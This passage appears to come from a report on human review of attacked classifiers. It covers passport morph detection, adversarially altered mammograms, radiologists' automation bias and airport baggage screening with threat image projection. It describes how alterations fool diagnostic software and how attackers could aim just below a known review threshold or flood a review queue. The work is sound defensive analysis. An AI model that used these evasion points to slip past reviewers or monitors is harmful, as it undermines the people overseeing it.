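Only about 1 alarm in 144 is real. The detector also misses 0.6 morphs a day on average, or three every five days.

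A team that can investigate 50 cases a day cannot investigate all 201 alarms. If it chose 50 at random, it would see a quarter of the morphs the detector flagged and find at most 0.35 a day. It would normally do better to raise the threshold so that only the photographs with the highest scores trigger alarms. To get down to 50 alarms, the office must cut the false alarm rate to about 0.25% and accept more misses. This will find more morphs than random selection as long as the detector still catches more than about 17% of them.

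The smaller team may still cost more than it saves. Suppose the detector catches 50% of morphs at the higher threshold. The team then finds one morph a day instead of 1.4. Finding the other 0.4 would take about 150 more investigations a day, or about 375 for each additional morph. At $50 per investigation, each additional morph would cost about $19,000 to find, which is cheap if a missed morph causes anything like $1 million in harm. In that case, the office should hire more investigators before it raises the threshold.

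The 70% detection rate is also optimistic for many applications. A leading differential detector achieves close to 70%, but it needs a genuine photograph for comparison. For a first passport, the office may have only the picture the applicant sent. If a single-image detector caught 30% of morphs from unfamiliar software, the office would still get about 200 false alarms a day but detect only 0.6 morphs, so about 1 alarm in 334 would be genuine.

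A false alarm rate that sounds low can still produce more alarms than a large office can investigate. Biometric Update reports that experts would accept false alarm and miss rates of about 2% in practice, and that the best detectors are approaching these rates for low-quality morphs. In this example, 2% would mean 400 false alarms a day.

### Why delays grow before the team is full

Even 50 alarms a day is too many for a team that can investigate 50. Alarms arrive irregularly, and investigators can't save the spare time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average time *w* that a case waits before someone starts work on it:

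$$w = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+v}{2}\cdot s.$$

Here *ρ* is the share of the team's capacity in use, *s* is the average time per case, and *v* measures how much that time varies (its variance divided by the square of its mean). The formula assumes that the team handles one case at a time and that cases arrive at random.

If the team works an eight-hour day, 50 cases take an average of 9.6 minutes each. The table shows the average wait when *v* is 1.

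| Alarms per day | Capacity in use | Average wait (working time) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 40 | 80% | 38 minutes |
| 45 | 90% | 1.4 hours |
| 48 | 96% | 3.8 hours |
| 49 | 98% | 7.8 hours |
| 50 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 48 alarms to 49 adds four hours to the average wait because the formula divides by the spare capacity, 1 − *ρ*. The extra alarm cuts spare capacity from 4% to 2%, which roughly doubles the wait.

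The office should therefore treat 0.25% as the maximum false alarm rate. A rate of 0.2% would produce about 41 alarms a day, with an average wait of about 44 minutes.

Waits also depend on how much investigation times vary. If every investigation took exactly 9.6 minutes, the waits would be half those in the table. If nine in ten took 5 minutes and the rest took 51, the average would still be 9.6 minutes, but the waits would be about 50% longer than in the table. Morph investigations may well vary in length, since a quick look can settle some cases while others require a search through old records.

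A wait of a few hours hardly matters for a passport that takes weeks to issue, although it would be unacceptable for a traveller at a border. A steady overload is a bigger problem for passport offices. At a false alarm rate of 0.3%, which NIST now uses in its summary table, the example office would receive about 61 alarms a day. Its backlog would grow by 11 cases a day and reach 220 after 20 working days. At 1%, the backlog after 20 working days would be about 3,000 cases, or 60 days' work.

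Long queues can also make reviewers less careful. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, checking one item delays all the others, so as the queue grows, a sensible reviewer checks fewer items and spends less time on each. In one example, the reviewer at first checks any item with at least an 11% chance of containing an error, but this threshold rises to 33% when risky items become more common and congestion grows. The model describes staff who check AI-written drafts, and its numbers come from assumed costs, so they don't predict how passport staff would behave. Still, the model suggests that a reviewer catch rate measured in a quiet week may be too high for a busy one, whether the extra cases come from holiday applications or a deliberate attempt to flood the team.

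Bartolucci and Vivo also warn that attackers who learn a fixed review threshold can aim just below it. They suggest making some inspections random, though a passport office with a full queue would have to find staff time for these too.

### Getting new evidence

An investigation is most useful when it gives the investigator information that the detector did not have. Looking at the same photograph again adds little. University of Reading's *The Morphing Attack* reports that people are poor at recognising morphs, based on research with more than 570 participants, including border guards and document examiners. University of Reading's *Man vs Machine* gives average accuracies of 64.7% for border guards and 72.6% for face comparison experts when they also had a trusted live photograph, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants did even worse when they saw only the suspect photograph.

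Suppose border guards check the 201 alarms and are 64.7% accurate on both morphs and honest photographs. They would clear 129 of the 200 honest applicants but still suspect the other 71. They would also clear about 0.5 of the 1.4 morphs. Among the cases they still suspected, 1 in 79 would be a morph, up from 1 in 144 before the check. The passport office would probably benefit less from a visual check, because its staff often have no live photograph.

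Training doesn't seem to make people much better at spotting morphed photographs. In a study reported in Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs, and telling people about morphs improved the result by only 10%.

Ngan and Grother's procedure for a passport office begins with two quick checks after a single-image alarm. The investigator looks for visible traces of blending and sees whether the information stored in the image file conflicts with what the applicant has said. A careful attacker may have left no evidence in either place. If the applicant is renewing a passport, the investigator can also compare the new photograph with earlier ones, by eye and with software. A search of the whole database may show that the photograph resembles a second person.

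These comparisons add evidence, but earlier photographs are useful only if they are genuine. If the applicant's last passport also used the same morph, comparing the two would make the new photograph look more trustworthy.

The final steps are to reject the application, keep the material as possible evidence of fraud and request a new photograph from a trusted source. If possible, the office should take this photograph itself, with the applicant present. It can then print the new photograph on the passport without having to decide whether the old one was a morph. An honest applicant loses some time but still gets a passport, and an accomplice can no longer rely on a blended picture to use that passport.

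Border officers have a harder problem because the suspect photograph is already on a passport. After an alarm from a differential detector, they send the traveller to a second inspection and take a better live photograph. Face recognition software then compares all three photographs. For an honest traveller, the new photograph should match the passport better than the first live one did, and the two live photographs should match each other best. If the new photograph still matches the passport much less well than two photographs of the same person normally match, poor image quality at the gate is unlikely to be the cause. A morph becomes more plausible, especially if the passport is fairly recent, although ageing, injury or surgery can also lower the match.

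Some passports also store fingerprints or iris images. Officials often collect these in person, so they are much harder to manipulate than a photograph supplied by the applicant. A second person trying to use the passport would also have to match them.

### Controls outside the classifier

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), argue that organisations can often manage attacks better by changing the process around a classifier than by making the classifier harder to fool. A more resistant classifier costs more to train and usually makes more mistakes on ordinary items.

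As with the defence for deferral rules, the lost accuracy is worth accepting only if attacks are common or harmful enough. In the paper's simple model, if all mistakes are equally harmful, a classifier that is 95% accurate can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy when 1% of its inputs are attacks. For the passport office, the limit is less than 0.01 percentage points.

But for a passport office, a missed morph is much worse than a false alarm. A false alarm leads to an investigation or a trip, while a missed morph may let two people share a passport for years. Adjusted for this difference, the same model would justify giving up a whole percentage point of accuracy if a missed morph were about 106 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. Many governments would probably think it is. Raff and colleagues treat governments as a special case because hostile states may attack them,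 and recommend that governments improve both the classifier and the process around it.

The argument for outside controls is stronger in one of their case studies. Fraudsters used stolen photographs and faked video to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office could have required fingerprints or, better still, registered people in person and given them a cryptographic key to prove their identity later. They did not test these measures, but someone who needs a key issued in person can't get one just by fooling a camera.

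NIST similarly concludes that the most effective defence for passports is to stop applicants from submitting manipulated photographs. The surest way is to have a trusted attendant present when the photograph is taken, but this could be expensive. Suppose that each supervised photograph costs the applicant and the office $30 in total and stops any morph. Photographing all 20,000 applicants would cost $600,000 a day. Photographing only the 201 whom the detector flags would cost about $6,000 and stop, on average, 1.4 of the two morphs. Supervising everyone to stop the other 0.6 would therefore cost another $594,000, or about $1 million per additional morph stopped.

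If a missed morph also costs $1 million, the break-even formula gives a miss rate of 29.7%. Below that rate, the office should call in only the applicants the detector flags. Above it, the office should take supervised photographs of everyone. A leading differential detector that misses 28% of morphs is just below the break-even rate. A single-image detector that misses more than 60% of morphs from unfamiliar software is far above it, so an office that relies on one has a much stronger case for supervised photographs of everyone.

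The result depends heavily on the assumed costs and on how common morphs are. If only 1 application in 20,000 contains a morph, the break-even miss rate rises to 59%. If a supervised photograph costs only $5, perhaps because applicants already visit an office to give fingerprints, the break-even rate falls to about 5%. The change would therefore cost much more in countries that take applications by post or online than in countries where applicants already come in.

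An average cost also doesn't show how the burden varies between applicants. Ngan and Grother note that some may have to travel a long way. They suggest letting certified photographers at places such as town halls and post offices take the pictures and send them directly to the passport agency. Photo booths and secure phone apps are more convenient, but without an attendant they need software to detect attempts to fool the camera, so the office would depend on another classifier that people can attack.

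Germany shows some of the practical difficulties. Its state-owned printer has installed photograph equipment at around 5,500 locations, and private companies supply other machines. Staff must be able to see the equipment at all times, which ruled out many lobbies and waiting areas that had room for it. According to Biometric Update, offices captured only about half of the photographs on site in August 2025. The rest arrived from a digital camera, a scan or the cloud. A foreign border gate that skipped morph detection for German passports would depend on all of these routes being secure.

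Raff and colleagues also recommend random audits. Here, that would mean taking supervised photographs of randomly chosen applicants whose photographs the detector accepted. As in the earlier audit example, the sample must be large because attacks are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 30,000 accepted photographs is a morph would take about 90,000 supervised photographs and cost $2.7 million, even if the audit found no morphs.

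Taking photographs under supervision also does not affect passports already in circulation, some of which will remain valid for almost ten years. Border gates will need morph detectors at least until those passports expire, and longer if other countries continue to accept photographs from applicants.

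## Altered mammograms and the radiologists who read them

Radiologists seldom have a reason to doubt a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, because their own hospital took it. But someone who broke into the hospital's network could alter the image before anyone read it. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) measured how often such alterations fool diagnostic software and how often radiologists recognise them. The paper mentions insurance fraud and the manipulation of clinical trials as possible motives, but doesn't estimate how often people alter mammograms.

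The researchers used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women in Pittsburgh. They trained a classifier to tell images with cancer from images without it, then altered the test images by either removing signs of cancer (evasion) or inserting them into healthy images (a forced false alarm).

| Alteration | Original images | Correct before the attack | Altered versions that fooled the software |
|---|---|---|---|
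| Signs of cancer removed | 74 | 44 (59.5%) | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| Signs of cancer inserted | 364 | 319 (87.6%) | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |
| Both | 438 | 363 (82.9%) | 251 of 363 (69.1%) |

The overall attack success rate of 69.1% mostly reflects attempts to force false alarms, which account for 319 of the 363 cases. A hospital worried about missed cancers should use the 95.5% success rate for hiding cancers, although it comes from only 44 images and its 95% interval runs from about 85% to 99%. That rate also excludes the 30 cancers that the software missed in unaltered images. The classifier was fairly weak, so an attacker often would not have needed to alter an image to hide a cancer from it.

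The same team built the classifier and the attack, so the result is closer to a white-box test than to what an outside attacker could expect. But each image had only one altered version, so the figures don't include anything an attacker might gain by trying again.

### What five readers recognised

Four radiologists and one radiology fellow, all specialists in breast imaging, then judged 436 mammograms as "real", "not real" or "unsure". Half were fake, but the readers didn't know how many. Next they studied 100 examples, without explanation, that each showed a real image, its altered version and the difference between them side by side. They then judged 440 new images, again half of them fake.

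The table shows the share of images that each reader identified correctly before and after this training session.

| Reader (years of experience) | All fakes | Fakes with cancer removed | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% → 30% | 24% → 22% | 94% → 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% → 65% | 39% → 32% | 65% → 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% → 51% | 34% → 59% | 100% → 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% → 70% | 68% → 84% | 94% → 95% |
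| 5 (under 1) | 44% → 27% | 50% → 22% | 61% → 65% |

Neither experience nor reading time explains which readers did well. Reader 4 had the best results and was the fastest, at about 7 seconds per image, while Reader 5 took about 19 seconds and did little better than guessing.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training helped the more experienced readers recognise fakes with little or no loss of accuracy on real images. Their figures support this for Reader 3 but hardly for Reader 2, whose accuracy rose by 14 percentage points on fakes and fell by 16 points on real images. A reader who simply became more suspicious of every image would show the same pattern, as would a classifier with a lowered threshold. Reader 1 gained almost nothing on fakes and lost 9 points on real images. Reader 5 got much worse at spotting fakes. On fakes with the cancer removed, which matter most for missed diagnoses,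 the five readers' average accuracy was 43% before training and 44% after. Each reader saw fewer than 40 such images per session, so the individual changes are uncertain, but there is little sign of a general benefit.

Mistakes on real images would matter a great deal in practice. If 1 mammogram in 10,000 were altered and every reader performed like Reader 4 before training, readers would catch an average of 0.7 fakes per 10,000 mammograms and fail to accept about 600 real ones. Only about 1 suspicion in 850 would be justified.

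### Passing both checks

If the software's errors and the readers' errors are independent, the share of attacks that pass both is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of fakes that the reader misses. Before training, this gives

$$0.691 \times (1 - 0.71) \approx 0.20 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.691 \times (1 - 0.29) \approx 0.49$$

for the best and worst readers. About 20% to 49% of attacks would therefore succeed. For cancer removal alone, the range is 31% to 73%.

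This calculation assumes that the readers' errors are independent of the software's, which may well be wrong. The break-even formula requires the reviewer catch rate on attacks that have already fooled the classifier, but these readers judged fakes of all kinds, including those the software classified correctly. If the most convincing fakes fool both people and software, more attacks will pass both checks than the calculation suggests. Without the assumption, the share of fakes that pass both checks could be anywhere from 0% to 29% with the best reader and from 40% to 69% with the worst.

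Even a correct figure for this experiment would not show how many fakes radiologists would catch in a hospital. The question alerted these readers that images might be fake, and half of them were. In ordinary work, radiologists look for disease and assume the image is real, so they would probably catch fewer fakes. They would also see the software's answer, which these readers did not.

Zhou and colleagues point out that radiologists normally have clinical notes and earlier images, which can help them spot an image of the wrong patient. Earlier images are less helpful when an attacker has removed a new cancer, because the woman's previous mammogram probably showed no cancer either.

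The images were also smaller than clinical mammograms, to make them easier to generate. Two readers repeated the test with even smaller images, and both were better at telling real from fake. This suggests that sharper fakes are harder to spot, although a full-size clinical image might also show flaws that weren't visible at the reduced sizes.

### Fakes made with newer software

The attack dates from 2021, and image generators have improved much since then. In a 2026 study by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues, 17 radiologists first assessed the quality of 154 X-rays and diagnosed them, without knowing that ChatGPT had generated half of them. Only 7 of the 17 noticed that some images were artificial, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. After the researchers told them, they distinguished real X-rays from generated ones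 with an average accuracy of 75%.

*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (Radiological Society of North America, 2026) reports that individual accuracy ranged from 58% to 92% and, as in Pittsburgh, did not correlate with years of experience. The 7 in 17 figure is not a catch rate for individual images. But ten radiologists worked through 77 fakes without remarking on any of them, so a catch rate measured when radiologists are told that fakes are present is probably too high for routine work.

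Other recent tests of synthetic images gave similar accuracy. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists correctly identified 74% of synthetic chest X-rays and 86% of real ones, and their group vote was 96.7% accurate. In *Anatomy-Aware Synthesis of Post-Contrast Breast MRI from Pre-Contrast Images* (2026), two breast radiology fellows were correct about 77% and 73% of the time, even though software had made the fakes from real breast scans.

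In another test, however, fakes based on a real image were much harder to recognise. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used two commercial image generators to make chest X-rays showing a particular disease, either from a written description alone or from a description and a healthy person's X-ray. Four radiologists identified 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone but only 34.0% of those based on a real image. They wrongly doubted 7.6% of the real X-rays. Fakes made up 80% of the set, though the readers didn't know this, so these rates are also hard to apply to a hospital.

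The researchers showed radiologists the fakes they had missed, each next to a real X-ray with the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake 79% of the time for one generator and 84% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Some clues were evidently visible all along, but hospitals rarely have a matching image they know is genuine.

The smallest alterations may be the hardest to recognise. In *LesionStudio* (2026), researchers inserted 30 artificial lesions into emission tomography scans, which are a different type of image from mammograms. A physician found 26 of them but could not tell them from real lesions better than chance. The study tested only one physician, and its purpose was to create realistic test images, not to deceive. Still, an attacker trying to force a false alarm needs the reader to find the inserted lesion. A biopsy or another scan could later correct that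 false alarm, but a woman whose cancer an attacker has removed from the image may get no further test until she has symptoms or her next screening appointment.

None of these newer studies tested attacks that remove signs of disease from an image, so the 24% to 68% range from Pittsburgh, despite its limitations, is still the closest evidence on that kind of attack.

### A wrong answer on the screen

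Some attacks change an image too slightly for a person to see. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a radiologist may easily catch these attacks, because the software's answer will contradict what the image plainly shows. This assumes that radiologists trust the image over the software.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption without altering any images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

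| Experience | Correct grades with a right suggestion | Correct grades with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists graded fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, although the evidence was in front of them. An attack that fools only the software can therefore still lead a person to the wrong decision.

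Part of the drop may reflect the loss of useful help, since the comparison is with correct advice. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later cases. Radiologists might put more trust in a real product that made fewer mistakes, which would make its rare mistakes more dangerous.

Experience gave more protection in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When software marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 19 of 30 to 7. Very experienced readers' ratings stayed at 19 of 30. Because the sample was so small and the software's errors were false alarms, the result is weak evidence of how experts respond to false reassurance.

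Wrong advice can also affect what a doctor does after grading the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents saw misleading estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had graded correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. A hospital that measured only the grades would miss these errors, so tests of human review should record the final decision about the patient.

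This makes the earlier range of 20% to 49% look optimistic. If a reassuring answer from the software halved the best reader's catch rate on removed cancers, from 68% to 34%, the share of these attacks that pass both checks would rise from 31% to 63%. The halving is an assumption, because no study described here showed radiologists an altered mammogram together with the software's wrong answer.

Radiologists may also trust the software too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, describes algorithmic aversion, in which people reject a system's advice. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) built a computer model in which trust rises and falls with the software's record, and found that an attack's effect depends on how much the person relies on the software at the time. The model contains no data from real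 people and assumes that an altered input never fools a person directly, although altered mammograms did fool some of the Pittsburgh readers. It is a reason to run experiments on how attacks affect people's trust, and few seem to exist. In a list of 9,275 papers on attacks against AI, Fan and colleagues found only 9 that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

### One reader or two

Human review can work well with a risk score when nobody is attacking the software that produces it. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, but never cleared a mammogram on its own. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

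The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in an earlier analysis, the arrangement reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers. That analysis did not show whether it also missed more cancers. The best test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

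Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published these results in January 2026.

| Result | With the software | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

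The rate of interval cancers with the software was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but doesn't prove that the software reduced interval cancers. For ordinary screening, the result is strong evidence that a hospital can give some mammograms to a single reader without missing more cancers.

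It does not show how the rule would perform if someone altered the images. An alteration that lowered the software's risk score could also remove the second reader. The Pittsburgh figures give a rough idea of the effect. The average reader there missed 57% of the fakes with cancer removed, so two readers working independently would both miss about 32%. An attacker who got a mammogram sent to one reader instead of two would therefore have a considerably better chance of success, even before the low score made the remaining reader less suspicious.

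*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting mammograms by risk can also shift radiologists' own thresholds without their noticing, because it changes the share of cancers in the pile they read. A radiologist who expects almost no cancers in the low-score pile may need stronger evidence before calling a woman back.

The trial's results would not reveal a small attack either. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the software group, so the rate of 1.55 per 1,000 means about 82 interval cancers. The 95% interval for that rate corresponds to between 65 and 102 cancers. Ten extra missed cancers would be a disaster for those women, but the total would still be well within ordinary variation.

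A screening programme could send a random share of low-score mammograms to two readers, but if an image had been altered, both would see the altered version and could miss the cancer.

### Checking the file

Software can sometimes detect changes that people can't see. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, tested detectors on very slight alterations that reduced a mammogram classifier's accuracy from 76.4% to 23.9%. The best detector distinguished altered mammograms from normal ones with 100% accuracy, and the weakest with 67.1%. Detection was less accurate when the changes were smaller, but those changes also reduced the classifier's accuracy less. The detectors had been trained on similar attacks, so the results don't show how well they would recognise the removal of a cancer, or an attack designed to fool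 the detector too.

A digital signature lets a hospital detect an altered mammogram without anyone having to spot the change in the image. RSNA recommends attaching one automatically when a technologist takes the image, and Wang and colleagues also propose logging every transfer. If someone changes the file afterwards, the signature no longer matches, and the hospital can retrieve the original or repeat the scan. Radiologists don't need to spend time on the check unless it fails, and it works equally well for low-score and high-score mammograms. It does not protect against someone who controls the scanner or can sign files, and a valid signature does not mean the software has read the image correctly.

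## Airport baggage and the search for rare threats

Like radiologists who read low-risk mammograms, airport screeners look at a great many images, and hardly any contain what they are looking for. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screened about 660 million passengers and 2 billion bags in the 2014 fiscal year, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Rarity alone makes people worse at finding things, so the same screener can have a high catch rate in one queue and a much lower one in another where threats are rarer.

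### From the scanner to the hand search

A cabin bag first goes through an X-ray machine or a computed tomography (CT) scanner, which produces a three-dimensional image. CT gives much more information than the older flat images, so some airports can let passengers leave electronics and approved liquids in their bags, according to Airports Council International's *AI-Based Algorithms Elevate Airport Security Screening* (2026). Software searches the image for explosives, weapons and other prohibited items. An officer can then rotate the image on three axes to examine anything suspicious (TSA, 2022).

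*Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes the officer's task at an older machine. If the software draws boxes around suspect items, the officer decides whether the boxes mark a real threat and whether the whole bag is safe. The officer can stop the belt, ask a colleague for advice, clear the bag or send it for a hand search.

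An alarm is an escalation only if officers see just the images that set one off. If an officer looks at every image, the alarm only changes where the officer looks. The hand search is an escalation in both cases, because it passes the bag to someone who can open it and find out what the image doesn't show.

Airports already use machines to screen checked bags for explosives. An officer examines the images they flag, a step that TSA calls on-screen alarm resolution. If the officer can't explain the alarm from the image, someone searches the bag.

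Officers don't choose the software's threshold. TSA's detection standards specify the items a machine must find, a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019). In that audit, GAO urged TSA to make sure machines still meet these standards after installation.

### Software that lets officers skip images

Until recently, software at cabin checkpoints mainly helped officers who looked at every bag. Newer products search CT images for a wider range of prohibited items, and some European approvals now let officers skip images in which the software finds nothing.

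The Netherlands approved one such product, from the company SeeTrue, in April 2025. The product also passed the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) tests in January 2026, according to SeeTrue (2026). Germany's federal police certified a competing product in November 2025. Its developer, Smiths Detection (2025), described the alerts as support for the operator. But the product's ECAC approval in April 2026 also covers "alarm-only" screening, in which operators can bypass routine images, Bielby (2026) reports in *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*. Both products appear on the equipment list that ECAC (2026) updated on 28 July.

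HSToday's *SeeTrue’s AI Screening Automation Software Achieves TSA Certification* reports that several U.S. airports serving 2026 World Cup host cities have installed SeeTrue's software, which shows its results on the operator's screen. In August 2026, Smiths Detection (2026) announced a TSA certification for its own prohibited-item software. Much of this information comes from the companies themselves, and a certificate shows only that a product met a standard, not how it performs against someone trying to fool it.

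### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked 12 people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, similar to X-rays of bags. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did. When tools were rare, they also decided much faster that a picture contained none. The rise in misses when targets are rare is called the prevalence effect.

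Finding one kind of target often doesn't keep people alert to another. In a test that mixed targets of differing rarity, observers missed 11% of the most common kind, 25% of the next and 52% of the rarest. The gap was even larger in a baggage-search game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, so the prevalence effect may not explain the whole gap.

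People seem to miss rare targets for two reasons. They want stronger evidence before they report a target, which is equivalent to raising a classifier's threshold and also reduces false alarms. They also search less thoroughly. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

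Some laboratory misses may be hasty key presses. Observers who were allowed to correct their last answer could catch their own mistakes, and airport officers can stop the belt or run it backwards. But Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that professionals also missed more targets when targets were rare. They tested 125 new TSA officers on five blocks of images, comparing a target prevalence of 50% with one of 5% or less. More experienced officers might do better.

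The effect also occurred among experienced radiologists in a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in normal work than in the separate session, where half the mammograms showed cancer.

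The strength of the effect at real checkpoints is uncertain. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), a laboratory study presented in May 2026, found the effect when observers were told whether each answer was right, but found no reliable increase in misses when they were not. Officers seldom find out that they have missed a real threat, so experiments with feedback may exaggerate the problem. But real bombs are far rarer than 1 bag in 100, and no practical experiment can include enough bags to test a rate that low.

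### A different catch rate in each queue

Prohibited items are fairly common in flagged bags and very rare in accepted ones. If the laboratory rates applied, the same officer would stop 93% of threats in flagged bags and 70% in accepted bags, even when the threats were equally hard to see.

Using the wrong catch rate for reviewers can reverse the decision about human review. In the earlier worked example, where a missed attack costs $1 million and a review costs $5, the break-even attack success rate is 5.3% if reviewers catch 93% of attacks and 7.1% if they catch 70%. If 6% of attacks get past the classifier in tests, reviewing a million items at the higher catch rate appears to prevent about $5.6 million in losses for a cost of $4.95 million. If reviewers actually catch 70%, it prevents only $4.2 million in losses, which is less than the review costs.

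These costs are not realistic for airports. Reviewing an image takes seconds, and losing an airliner would cost far more than $1 million, so reviewing accepted bags can be worth the cost even with a poor catch rate. The airport still needs the correct catch rate to know how much protection it would lose by reviewing only the bags that trigger an alarm.

Let *g* be the share of flagged attacks that officers stop, while *h* remains the share of accepted attacks that they stop. If officers examine every image, and hand searches never fail, the share of attacks that gets through is

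$$a(1-h) + (1-a)(1-g).$$

With alarm-only screening, nobody examines the accepted bags, so the share becomes

$$a + (1-a)(1-g).$$

Suppose the software accepts 10% of attacks (*a*), and screeners who inspect every bag catch 70% of the attacks it accepts (*h*) and 93% of those it flags (*g*). Then 9.3% of attacks get through. If screeners inspect only the flagged bags, 16.3% get through. The difference is *ah*, the share of attacks that the software accepts but screeners would have caught.

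Officers might become better at resolving alarms if they no longer had to look at the other images. To make up for the loss, *g* would have to rise by *ah*/(1 − *a*), which here is 7.8 percentage points. That is impossible because it would take the catch rate above 100%. If the software accepted only 2% of attacks, an improvement of 1.4 points would be enough. Alarm-only screening could then be safer as well as faster, but only if the 2% comes from tests in which people seriously tried to fool the software, not from the detection rate for items that passengers forgot to remove from their bags.

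Even a realistic test can produce a catch rate that doesn't apply to either queue. Speed and colleagues designed a two-hour experiment for about 240 officers, each of whom would see bombs or bomb parts in 99 of 1,000 bags. That frequency makes sense for testing whether officers get worse during a long session, but the resulting catch rate would greatly overestimate how many bombs they find in the ordinary stream.

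### Measuring officers with test images

Airports can use threat image projection to measure officers' catch rate during normal work, without waiting for a real attack. The system adds a picture of a fictional threat, such as a gun or an explosive, to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The officer should notice it and call for a search. The system records every image it inserts, so the share that officers find gives a running estimate of their catch rate.

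It takes time to estimate a single officer's catch rate precisely. At 10 seconds per image, the figure Speed and colleagues used to plan their experiment, an officer would see 180 bags in a 30-minute session and 900 in a day of five sessions. If 1% of the bags contained a test image, the officer would see nine test images a day. After 50 test images, or about six working days, a measured catch rate of 70% would still have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 4.5 points would take about 400 test images, or 44 working days.

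For individual assessments, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results and using a large library of threats that represents the items officers need to find. Choosing between review and automation requires only the average catch rate, which is easier to estimate. A hundred officers would see 900 test images in one day, enough to estimate that rate with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if the results are independent.

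Test images also make threats seem more common. If 1 bag in a million contains a bomb and the system adds a test image to 1 in 100, the officer sees something resembling a threat about 10,000 times as often. This should reduce the prevalence effect, although Wolfe's observers still missed 30% of the tools when 1 in 100 bags contained one. The measured catch rate applies only while the test images continue, because officers might become less vigilant if an airport stopped inserting them after a good result.

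It is unclear how much known test items help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and others to improve the search for rare targets, including having people search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. The only one that worked interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and observers received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each case.

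### Whether test images resemble attacks

A test image is useful only if screeners respond to it as they would to a real threat. Screeners who rated a representative sample of these images judged that 24% had visible flaws and 26% showed unrealistic scenarios. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that an artificial appearance could undermine the method. If screeners found 95% of the flawed images because they looked odd, but only 70% of the others, the measured catch rate would be 76%.

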